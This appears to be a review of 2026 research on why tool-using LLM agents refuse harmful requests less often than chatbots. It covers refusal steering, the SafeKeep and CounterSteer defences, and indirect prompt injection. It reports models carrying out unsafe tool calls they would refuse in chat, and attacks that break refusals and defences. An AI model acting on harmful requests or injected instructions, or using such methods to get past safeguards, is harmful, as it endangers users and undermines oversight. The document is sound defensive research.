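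Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate also depends heavily on the test set-up. The model refused 93.9% of the harmful tasks in Andriushchenko and colleagues' original AgentHarm test, where it also had tools. That test and Rodríguez and colleagues' single-step test used different prompts, tool-call formats and ways of counting refusals. Rodríguez and colleagues also ran a version that let the agent take as many steps as it needed. Llama 3.1 8B ended 31.6% of those runs with a refusal, compared with 7.5% in the single-step test on the same tasks. For the other seven models, the two rates differed by at most about 7 percentage points, so the single-step rate is usually a fair estimate of the rate in longer runs.

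A smaller experiment suggests that refusal also falls on tasks that are not openly malicious. The system prompt prohibited sharing private information with unauthorised people, and the models received 250 requests to do so. Llama 3.1 8B refused 99.6% of them in chat and 0.4% when it had to use an email or messaging tool. Qwen3 8B's refusal rate fell from 86.4% to zero, while Gemma 4 12B's fell only from 56.4% to 48.4%. The change in gpt-oss 20B was too small to distinguish from chance.

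### The models still represent the harm

A model might refuse less with tools because the extra text obscures the harm in the request. To test this, Rodríguez and colleagues computed a harm direction from chat prompts at the last position before the answer, then used it to score the same tasks in the tool setting. The AUROC was 0.76 to 0.91 with tools, compared with 0.81 to 0.95 on chat prompts. The harm is therefore somewhat harder to detect with tools, but still largely detectable.

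The models represent harm somewhat differently in tool prompts than in chat, though. A harm direction computed from tool prompts had a cosine similarity of only 0.22 to 0.71 with the one from chat. Noise does not explain the difference, because two estimates from separate halves of the tasks in the same setting had a similarity of at least 0.94.

The neurons that contribute to the harm signal also differ between chat and tool use. Rodríguez and colleagues identified one group of later-layer neurons that contributed more in chat and another that contributed more with tools, then fixed each group at its average activation for harmless tasks. In all seven dense models, which use all their weights for every token, the chat group mattered more to the harm signal in chat and the tool group mattered more with tools. Attention heads did not divide as clearly.

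### A higher threshold for refusing

If harm can still be read from a model's activations when it has tools, the drop in refusals must come largely from how the model uses that information. Rodríguez and colleagues compared refusal rates for tasks with similar projections onto a harm direction. In chat, the models refused most harmful tasks, even those with low projections. With tools, refusals rose abruptly at a certain projection, from rare below it to common above it. Among the third of harmful tasks with the lowest projections, refusal rates were 43 to 98 percentage points lower with tools than in chat. The gap was smaller among the third with the highest projections.

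Suppose harm readings run from 0 to 10, and a model refuses above 2 in chat but only above 6 with tools. Two harmless requests have readings of 0 and 1, and three harmful ones have readings of 3, 5 and 9.

| Harm reading | In chat | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 (harmless) | Answers | Acts |
| 3 (harmful) | Refuses | Acts |
| 5 (harmful) | Refuses | Acts |
| 9 (harmful) | Refuses | Refuses |

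The model refuses all three harmful requests in chat but only one with tools. Yet every harmful request has a higher reading than every harmless one in both settings, so the AUROC is 1 in both. A probe on the activations would catch the two requests that the model no longer refuses. A steering strength chosen in chat could easily be too low with tools, since adding 2 would raise the reading of 5 above the higher threshold, but not the reading of 3.

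Giving models tools also lowered the readings themselves in most cases. But the activations moved just as much along random directions, so the drop looks like a general effect of the different input rather than a specific loss of the harm signal.

The threshold account also predicts that refusals with tools should be easier to break. In the example, the request at 9 is 7 above the threshold in chat but only 3 above it with tools, so an attack that lowered the reading by 4 would succeed only with tools. Rodríguez and colleagues found this pattern when they took tasks that a model refused in both settings and attacked both refusals with the same effort. In all seven models tested, the attack broke more refusals with tools than in chat. In Llama 3.1 70B, it broke every refusal with tools and none in chat. Each model had only 8 to 12 tasks, so the direction of the result is more reliable than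 its size.

The threshold summarizes the models' behavior, and nobody has yet found a part of the network that sets it. In five of the eight models, the chat threshold lies below every harmful task tested, so its exact position is unknown. "Perceived harm" may also be too simple a name for the reading. Rodríguez and colleagues took the reading at the end of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found mainly a refusal signal. In Rodríguez and colleagues' own data, the harm and refusal directions at that position were closely aligned, so the reading may already include part of the decision to refuse.

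The internal findings do not extend to gpt-oss 20B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLP blocks. Like the other models, it refused less with tools, but the neurons selected for one setting did not consistently matter more in that setting. Rodríguez and colleagues also switched off the models' reasoning modes where they could. Many agents reason before they act, and written reasoning can make refusal more or less likely, so the refusal gap might be larger or smaller in those agents.

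It is also unclear which stage of training creates the gap. Safety training may have included too few examples with tools, or training in tool use may have rewarded models for completing whatever task they received. Rodríguez and colleagues studied only finished models. Repeating their measurements on one model after each training stage could show when the two thresholds start to differ.

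## What steering achieves in tool-using agents

A refusal vector tuned in chat may be too weak for an agent if the model needs a higher harm reading to refuse when it has tools. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) measured how well such a vector works when the model has tools. They wrote 2,304 prompts, half of them harmful, about finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request appears in three versions: as a plain chat message, with tools available, and with tools and extra pressure to comply.

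Each field has five tools, and each tool has one forbidden action, such as opening a protected record or skipping a required approval. Ordinary code checks the model's tool calls against these 20 forbidden actions, so no language model judges them. The code also flags 1.4% to 3.4% of harmless runs, depending on the model. The software records the calls without executing them, and each run is a single response.

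### Refused in chat, attempted with tools

Among the harmful requests that a model refused in chat, the main measure is the share that led to an unsafe tool call once the model had tools. Without extra pressure, this share ranged from 10% to 52%.

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Of those, unsafe call with tools | Unsafe calls prevented by restoring the refusal signal | Prevented because the model made a safe call instead |
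|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% | 24% | 9% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 20% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 13% | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 90% | 3% |
| Command R7B | 67% | 10% | 34% | 6% |

Command R7B called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe, so its low figure in the third column doesn't mean that it acts carefully. The tool versions of the prompts also name specific tools, so the wording changes along with the setting. Rodríguez and colleagues kept the wording fixed and still found a large drop in refusals.

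Gupta and colleagues computed the difference between the models' mean activations on harmful and harmless chat prompts, then measured each prompt's projection onto it as a refusal signal. The projection was lower with tools in every model except Llama. In all five models, a lower projection predicted an unsafe tool call fairly well, with an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.86.

The refusal direction is much less useful as a control. For each harmful request with tools, the researchers reset the projection onto this direction to its value in the matching chat prompt. If the projection was 5 in chat and 3 with tools, for example, they added 2 along the direction, so the steering strength was set separately for each request. This prevented 13% to 34% of unsafe calls in four models and 90% in Gemma. In most of these cases, the model stopped calling tools instead of making a safer call. Of the calls Qwen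 still made, 89% were unsafe.

### The cost in harmless tool use

Gupta and colleagues also tried plain steering at several fixed strengths. The table omits settings where at least a quarter of the outputs degenerated.

| Model and strength | Harmful requests leading to an unsafe call | Harmless requests for which the model used a tool | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, mild | 54% → 39% | 66% → 63% | 0% → 1% |
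| Qwen3 14B, stronger | 54% → 24% | 66% → 48% | 0% → 8% |
| Mistral 7B, mild | 27% → 17% | 51% → 52% | 3% → 3% |
| Mistral 7B, stronger | 27% → 1% | 51% → 5% | 3% → 8% |
| Command R7B, mild | 12% → 4% | 42% → 40% | 3% → 18% |
| Gemma 3 27B, mild | 12% → 4% | 39% → 7% | 22% → 14% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, mild | 52% → 36% | 93% → 71% | 3% → 23% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, stronger | 52% → 2% | 93% → 12% | 3% → 41% |

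The mild setting for Mistral worked best, preventing more than a third of unsafe calls with no measurable downside. No setting removed nearly all unsafe calls while leaving the model useful. At the stronger setting, Mistral's refusal rate was only 8%, but the model had almost stopped using tools. An evaluation that counted only written refusals would not detect the drop in tool use.

Even the moderate reductions in harmless tool use affect many requests in real traffic. Suppose an agent receives 10,000 requests like those in the test, 100 of them harmful. The stronger setting for Qwen would prevent 30 unsafe calls but also stop tool use on about 1,780 harmless requests, or 59 for each unsafe call prevented. At the mild setting, the ratio is about 20 to one.

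Steering had a larger effect on whether the models called tools than on how safely they used them. At the mild setting, 73% of the calls Llama still made on harmful requests were unsafe, up from 67% without steering. *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026) suggests a reason. It found that one direction controlled how often a Qwen3 model called a search tool, a calculator and Python. If a refusal vector overlaps with a general direction like this, it will also discourage harmless calls.

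These results may understate what a good refusal vector can do. Gupta and colleagues chose the layer where the harmful and harmless averages were furthest apart, which favours late layers because activations usually grow longer with depth. All five chosen layers were more than 80% of the way through the model, beyond the limit that Arditi and colleagues set. Only Command R7B's vector stayed within their limit on side effects. In Mistral and Gemma, adding the vector at full size to harmless chat prompts produced almost no refusals, so it barely worked as a refusal vector. Llama's rate of unsafe calls without any intervention also varied from 29% to 61% between experiments, so small changes in its rate are weak evidence of an effect.

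### One method, different effects in seven models

*Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) reduced the agent's decision to whether to call a single tool. Each of 296 harmful requests came with a web address, and the tool returned a stored copy of that page. Seven open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters called it for between 8% and 90% of the harmful requests. When asked only to summarise the same page, they called it at least 95% of the time, so they had no general difficulty with the tool.

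The researchers computed a refusal direction from the difference between refusals and helpful answers, without the tool. They then steered with it at the point where the model decides whether to call the tool, and subtracted the effect of a random vector of the same strength. They also fine-tuned each model on 80 written refusals and 80 ordinary answers, none of which involved tools. The last two columns give the change in harmful tool use in percentage points.

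| Model | Harmful calls accompanied by a written refusal | Steering | Fine-tuning on written refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 46.6% | −71.4 | −61.5 |
| Hermes 3 8B | 44.0% | −33.3 | −54.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% | −5.8 | −19.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 43.2% | +11.9 | Output broke down |

In Qwen 2.5, refusal steering made harmful tool use more common. The other three models provided little evidence about steering's effect, because Mistral 7B seldom called the tool even without steering, and random vectors alone had already pushed the measure to its limit in the other two. Nawal and colleagues chose a separate steering strength for each model and describe these choices as exploratory, so the largest effects may shrink in a fresh test. Still, a defender cannot assume that a method that works in one model will work in another.

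Fine-tuning reduced harmful tool calls more than steering did in two of the three models where both comparisons are usable. All three still used the tool for at least 94.9% of harmless requests. Fine-tuning failed in the other four models. Two stopped calling the tool for harmless requests, one called it noticeably less often, and Qwen produced repeated fragments of tool calls. The researchers trained each model only once.

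Across all seven models, 33.6% of harmful calls came with a genuine refusal in the same turn. Both came before the page arrived, so new information cannot explain the contradiction. Cartagena and Teixeira had scored only the final message, so they could not rule out that the model refused because of the data it had seen.

An agent that doesn't call a tool can still give a harmful answer. Mistral 7B called the tool for only 8% of harmful requests, but when it made no call, it gave a harmful answer from memory 64.5% of the time. A steering vector that merely discouraged tool use could therefore lower the number of harmful calls without reducing harm. A test of a steered agent has to score the written answer as well as the call.

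In another experiment in the study, the researchers replaced parts of each request with neutral wording and measured how often the models called the tool. Neutralising what the user wanted done changed the rate by 19 percentage points on average, while neutralising the topic changed it by 8. The replacements also altered how natural some requests sounded, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. But the result suggests that a gate based mainly on topics, or on objects as in SAFE-Dict, would miss much of what distinguishes a harmful request to an agent.

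### Tool descriptions in JSON

In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the part of an agent's input that weakens refusal. They took 400 harmful requests that involve tools and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write a harmless version of each, changing as little as possible. Llama 3.1 8B refused 58% of the harmful requests when run as a chatbot and 3% when run as an agent.

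They then computed a refusal direction from chat prompts and added the parts of the agent input one at a time. The table shows how well the direction still separated harmful requests from harmless ones, measured by AUROC.

| Input | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Plus the agent's role | 0.933 | 0.894 | 0.916 |
| Plus instructions for using tools | 0.891 | 0.863 | 0.885 |
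| Plus tool schemas | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| Full input, with the tools in plain text | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |
| Full input, with nonsense words in the schemas | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.827 |

The schemas account for the largest drop in AUROC. Adding them alone lowered it by about 0.10. Pan and colleagues report an average drop of 0.136, but that figure compares the full agent input with chat, so it also includes the effect of the instructions. Rewriting the schemas as plain text recovered nearly all of the loss they caused, while replacing their words with nonsense made little difference. Length cannot be the main reason, because chat prompts padded to the length of the agent input still scored between 0.87 and 0.92.

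The plain-text version keeps the schema's meaning but drops its format. A schema for a calendar tool would nest the name, description and type of each field inside several pairs of braces. The plain version would read "create_event(title, date)", followed by a line on what the tool does and a line on each field. Pan and colleagues suggest that models have seen schemas mostly in training examples that end in a tool call, so the format has become a cue to call a tool.

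To test whether the format causes unsafe calls, they computed a schema direction. For each harmful request, they subtracted the activation with plain-text tools from the activation with schemas, and averaged the differences. In Llama, this direction pointed partly away from the refusal direction at every layer. The same calculation on harmless requests gave a direction that pointed away from refusal in the early layers and towards it in the later ones. They then steered against the harmful version while the model wrote its response:

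h' = h − αs

where s is the schema direction scaled to length one. They ran this test only on Llama 3.1 8B.

| α | Made the harmful call | Refused | Invalid output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| 4 | 45% | 47.5% | 7.5% |
| 8 | 2.5% | 20% | 77.5% |
| 12 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

At α = 4, steering turned almost half of the harmful calls into refusals. At α = 8, harmful calls nearly disappeared, but mostly because the output no longer made sense. Judged only by the number of harmful calls, α = 8 would look better.

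Pan and colleagues take the result at α = 4 as causal evidence that schemas weaken refusal. The result shows that moving activations along this direction changes what the model does, but the direction may mainly represent "a tool call comes next". Steering against it would then push the model towards ordinary text, and the model has learned to refuse when it responds to harmful requests in text. Testing an equally strong random vector and a set of harmless requests would help to separate these explanations. The harmless requests matter most to a defender, since a vector that discourages every tool call would produce the same table.

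### SafeKeep: judging the request in plain text

The same finding led Pan and colleagues to a defence that does no steering. SafeKeep separates the decision to help from the use of the tools:

1. The software shows the model the request and a plain-text description of the tools, and asks whether carrying out the request would be unsafe.
2. If the model answers no, the agent runs as usual, with the original schemas.
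3. If it answers yes, the software blocks the tools and begins the reply with a short refusal, which the model then completes.

The model that runs the agent also does the judging. SafeKeep needs no access to activations, so it works with commercial models too, but each request takes an extra run of the model.

SafeKeep raised the average refusal rate for harmful tasks on AgentHarm from 23.8% to 70.6%. The table compares it with a version that uses the same question but leaves the tools in JSON.

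| Model | No safeguard | Judging with schemas | SafeKeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.0% | 6.2% | 72.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 11.3% | 36.9% | 73.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 40.3% | 70.5% | 79.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.6% | 66.4% | 57.4% |

In Llama, the plain-text description accounts for nearly all of the gain, while in the two commercial models, most of it comes from simply asking the question. GPT-5.4 mini refused more harmful tasks when it judged them with schemas, but it apparently refused many harmless ones too. The test has equal numbers of harmful and harmless tasks, so the model's overall accuracy and refusal rate imply that it handled about 57% of harmless tasks correctly with schemas and 87% with SafeKeep.

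By the same calculation, SafeKeep lowered the average share of harmless tasks handled correctly from about 98% to 89%. Overall accuracy, which Pan and colleagues emphasise, rose because half of the test's tasks are harmful and the additional correct refusals outnumbered the new mistakes. In ordinary traffic, where nearly all requests are harmless, accuracy would fall.

SafeKeep's 72.2% for Llama and the 47.5% from steering come from different test sets, so they don't show that rewriting the tool descriptions, as SafeKeep does, works better than steering. SafeKeep does have the practical advantage that it cannot garble a tool call, because it doesn't intervene in the computation that writes the call.

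### A weaker signal or a higher threshold

Pan and colleagues argue that tool schemas weaken the model's refusal signal. Rodríguez and colleagues argue that the model still represents the harm but needs a stronger signal before it refuses. These explanations are hard to tell apart using refusal rates alone, because lowering every signal by a fixed amount has the same effect on refusals as raising the threshold by that amount. To separate them, researchers have to compare requests with equally strong signals, or restore a weakened signal to its original strength.

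Rodríguez and colleagues found that models refused much less often with tools than without them, even when the readings were similar. Gupta and colleagues in effect restored the signal, but this prevented at most about a third of unsafe calls in four of the five models. It should have restored most refusals if a weaker signal were the whole explanation. Llama 3.1 70B made many unsafe calls although its signal had not measurably fallen.

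The refusal signal can weaken and the threshold can rise at the same time. Suppose a request's signal is 5 in chat and 4 with tools, while the threshold rises from 2 to 6. Restoring the signal to 5 still leaves it below the new threshold, so the model acts. If the signal had instead fallen from 7 to 5, restoring it to 7 would produce a refusal. This would explain why Gupta and colleagues could prevent some unsafe calls and not others. Their late layer and single direction may also have captured only part of the refusal signal.

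The three studies agree more on their measurements than on their explanations. In all three, the harm or refusal signal remains well above chance with tools, though it usually becomes weaker or less clear. Pan and colleagues found that the agent's role barely affected the signal, and Rodríguez and colleagues found that the role alone barely affected refusals. A direction computed from chat prompts also fits tool prompts poorly. Gupta and colleagues found cosine similarities of 0.21 to 0.80 between chat and tool-prompt directions, close to the 0.22 to 0.71 that Rodríguez and colleagues measured. In Pan and colleagues' test on Llama, a direction recomputed from agent prompts reached an AUROC of 0.834, compared with 0.740 for the chat direction. About half of the apparent loss of signal in that test therefore came from measuring it along the chat direction.

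The studies disagree about whether the drop is specific to refusal. Rodríguez and colleagues found that activations moved just as far along random directions, which suggests that changing the input shifts activations in general. Pan and colleagues changed only the format of the tools and found that activations moved consistently away from refusal for harmful requests but not for harmless ones. Their comparison is cleaner, but it covers only one model.

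Schemas probably weaken the signal, but a higher threshold seems to account for more of the lost refusals. Repeating Rodríguez and colleagues' comparison at equal readings, this time with plain-text tools, would show whether the format also raises the threshold. If only the signal had changed, a defender could simply restore its chat value, but a higher threshold means pushing past that value and risking effects on more harmless requests.

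### Vectors computed from actions

A vector built from tool calls should suit an agent better than one built from chat. Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, gave models requests to misuse tools, sampled four responses to each and recorded the share z that contained an unsafe call. They then weighted each request's activation A by how far its share lay from the average:

d ∝ Σ (z − z̄) · A

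If three requests have shares of 0, 0.25 and 0.5, the average is 0.25 and the weights are −0.25, 0 and 0.25. The vector d therefore points from requests the model handles safely towards those it doesn't, and the defender subtracts it.

A model may make too few unsafe calls to give a usable vector. Bonás and colleagues therefore also took the shares from a compressed copy of each model, while using the original's activations. Two of the compressed copies made more unsafe calls than their originals, but the copy of Llama 3.1 8B made fewer. The two sets of shares produced vectors with similar effects.

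The protective effect was large in the Llama models and small elsewhere. A vector computed in five languages reduced unsafe calls in Llama 3.1 8B by 22 percentage points in Arabic, which was not one of the five. A vector translated from a smaller model into a larger model's activation space reduced unsafe calls by 35 points in Llama 3.1 70B and by 8 in Ministral 3 14B. The Llama figure ranged from 12 to 39 points depending on which of three judges assessed the calls. Neither Qwen model had made an unsafe call in the data used to set the steering strength, so the researchers didn't steer them towards safety.

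Scores on ordinary function calls dropped by less than three points, a much smaller loss of tool use than Gupta and colleagues found. The source of the vector may be one reason. Another is that Bonás and colleagues accepted only steering strengths that caused a drop of at most five points in a preliminary test. But they tested routine function calls, whereas Gupta and colleagues' harmless requests came from the same sensitive fields as the harmful ones.

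The vectors were also tested in agents that took several steps and received feedback from simulated software. Across 400 tasks, steering reduced the share of unsafe runs from 59.5% to 41.5% in Llama 3.1 8B, but did not reduce it significantly in Ministral 3 8B. The Llama result is direct evidence that steering can make whole runs safer, although many remained unsafe.

### Steering only at dangerous steps

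A fixed steering vector affects every step of an agent's run, including the harmless ones. *Agent MechSuits* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied conditional steering to agents that type commands into a computer. Before each command, a probe reads the activation at the last token and predicts whether the coming step is harmful. If it predicts harm, the software adds a vector that changes only ten of the activation's numbers. A separate language model tries different strengths for the vector, scores the resulting commands for safety and usefulness, and keeps the best.

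The probe correctly classified between 95% and 99% of steps on new tasks. The researchers tested the steering on the first harmful step from each malicious task.

| Model | Harmful steps, unsteered | With a safety reminder | With steering | Collapsed output, unsteered → steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.8% | 47.6% | 16.7% | 2.4% → 28.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 91.3% | 82.6% | 4.4% | 4.4% → 13.0% |
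| Gemma 2 9B | 92.9% | 64.3% | 14.3% | 0% → 14.3% |

A collapsed output repeats itself or breaks off mid-sentence. This is a nuisance in a chatbot, but an agent that issues half a command could leave a computer in a bad state. The samples are also small, and Gemma's percentages are consistent with a test of only 14 steps.

Some of the improvement in the table may come from having several attempts and a capable judge rather than from the steering vector. The search took about eight tries per flagged step, and the outside model picked the best one. That model could also have simply blocked the command. Luo and colleagues recommend combining their method with sandboxing, permissions and human or automated review.

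The main test scored isolated steps, so it doesn't show what an agent does next. An agent that declines one command may still go on with the task, as Kumar and colleagues' browser agents sometimes did. The probe could catch or miss the harm at each further step.

### Instructions hidden in tool results

An agent can also do harm when its user has asked for nothing wrong. A web page or email may contain text written to take control of any agent that reads it, an attack known as indirect prompt injection. The agent should ignore the hidden instruction and finish the user's task, so refusal is the wrong goal here.

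The command-line study included a small test of this kind, but the gate failed to trigger the steering reliably. Its probe was trained on messages from malicious users and did not reliably detect malicious text in a tool result. When the researchers switched the steering on by hand at the right moment, the attack success rate fell from 86.7% to 6.7% with no collapsed outputs.

Russinovich (2026), in *CounterSteer*, avoids the need for a gate that recognises attacks. The method computes the difference in means between hidden instructions that a model followed and ones it resisted, which gives a direction d for treating text as an instruction. It subtracts this direction from every token of every tool result as the model reads it, then restores the activation's original length:

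h' = ‖h‖ · (h − ασd) / ‖h − ασd‖

where σ adjusts the strength to the spread of activations along d. The system prompt, the user's message and the model's own output receive no direct change. The software needs to know only where each tool result begins and ends.

Russinovich tested the method on AgentDojo, a set of multi-step tasks with attacks planted in the tool results. The last column gives the steered model's performance on attack-free tasks as a share of the unsteered model's.

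| Model | Attack success rate | Ordinary performance kept |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 20B | 47.5% → 7.9% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3 30B | 48.9% → 7.2% | 94.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 23.9% → 0.6% | 92.9% |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 22.2% → 5.6% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0% → 5.0% | 100% |

(Llama solved only about a quarter of the ordinary tasks to begin with, so it had little to lose.)

These are the strongest results for steering in agents, and they partly hold against attackers who adapt. An automated attacker that rewrote its text after seeing the defended agent's behaviour succeeded in 17.5% of attempts against gpt-oss 20B, compared with 67.3% without the defence. The figures for Qwen3 30B were 18.8% and 73.0%. CounterSteer's problem is easier than that of refusal steering, because the software can already identify which text should never be treated as instructions. Refusal steering has no such boundary, since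 harmful and harmless requests both arrive in the user's message.

The method is much weaker against attacks that alter only a value in the tool call, such as an address, rather than the agent's choice of tool. A search over different wordings broke the defence on 13 of 18 test cases. Russinovich's probes could detect this decision only from the activations at the point where the model wrote the altered value, not from the hidden instruction. By then, the instruction had passed into the model's own reasoning, which the method doesn't steer. Steering while the model was writing did not help either. Russinovich recommends a separate check on where each value in a tool call came from.

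The method also offers little protection against a malicious document if the user tells the agent to follow the document's instructions. Steering can also impair the model's reasoning about the steered text. When Russinovich placed test questions inside a tool result, gpt-oss 20B did as well as before on school mathematics but scored 10.8 points lower on multiple-choice questions and 15.2 points lower on following detailed instructions.

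One of the discarded vectors cleanly separated successful attacks from failed ones as measured by AUROC, yet steering with it left the attack success rate at about 30%. A direction can reflect the model's decision without causing it, so a vector that detects unsafe calls well may still be poor for steering.

### Taking chat-based gates into agents

Russinovich chose not to use CAST's gate and reports that AlphaSteer did worse than a fixed vector in a pilot. That pilot concerned hidden instructions, so it doesn't show how AlphaSteer would handle harmful requests from users. None of these agent studies tested CAST or JBShield on such requests, but the way the three methods work suggests where they would have trouble.

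CAST gets its condition vector and threshold from chat prompts. Harm directions change considerably when tools are present, and CAST has misclassified school mathematics as harmful, so a page of JSON could easily trigger it. If AlphaSteer's harmless examples contain no tool schemas, harmless requests to an agent may fall outside the protected directions and receive part of the refusal vector. Adding harmless tool requests to the calibration data is an obvious remedy for both methods.

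JBShield suits agents poorly for a more basic reason: it relies on the model to refuse undisguised harmful requests, and models with tools often carry them out. Zhang and colleagues' simpler version, which detects and strengthens only the harm concept, would fit agents better, but it would have to raise the harm signal above the higher threshold without also stopping harmless tool calls.

Circuit breakers, a trained alternative to steering, set a demanding standard by preventing most harmful function calls without reducing performance on ordinary ones. Their training included harmful function calls, so a fair comparison would give steering the same kind of examples. It would also let the agents run to the end of their tasks and count harmful actions, harmful answers and unfinished harmless tasks.
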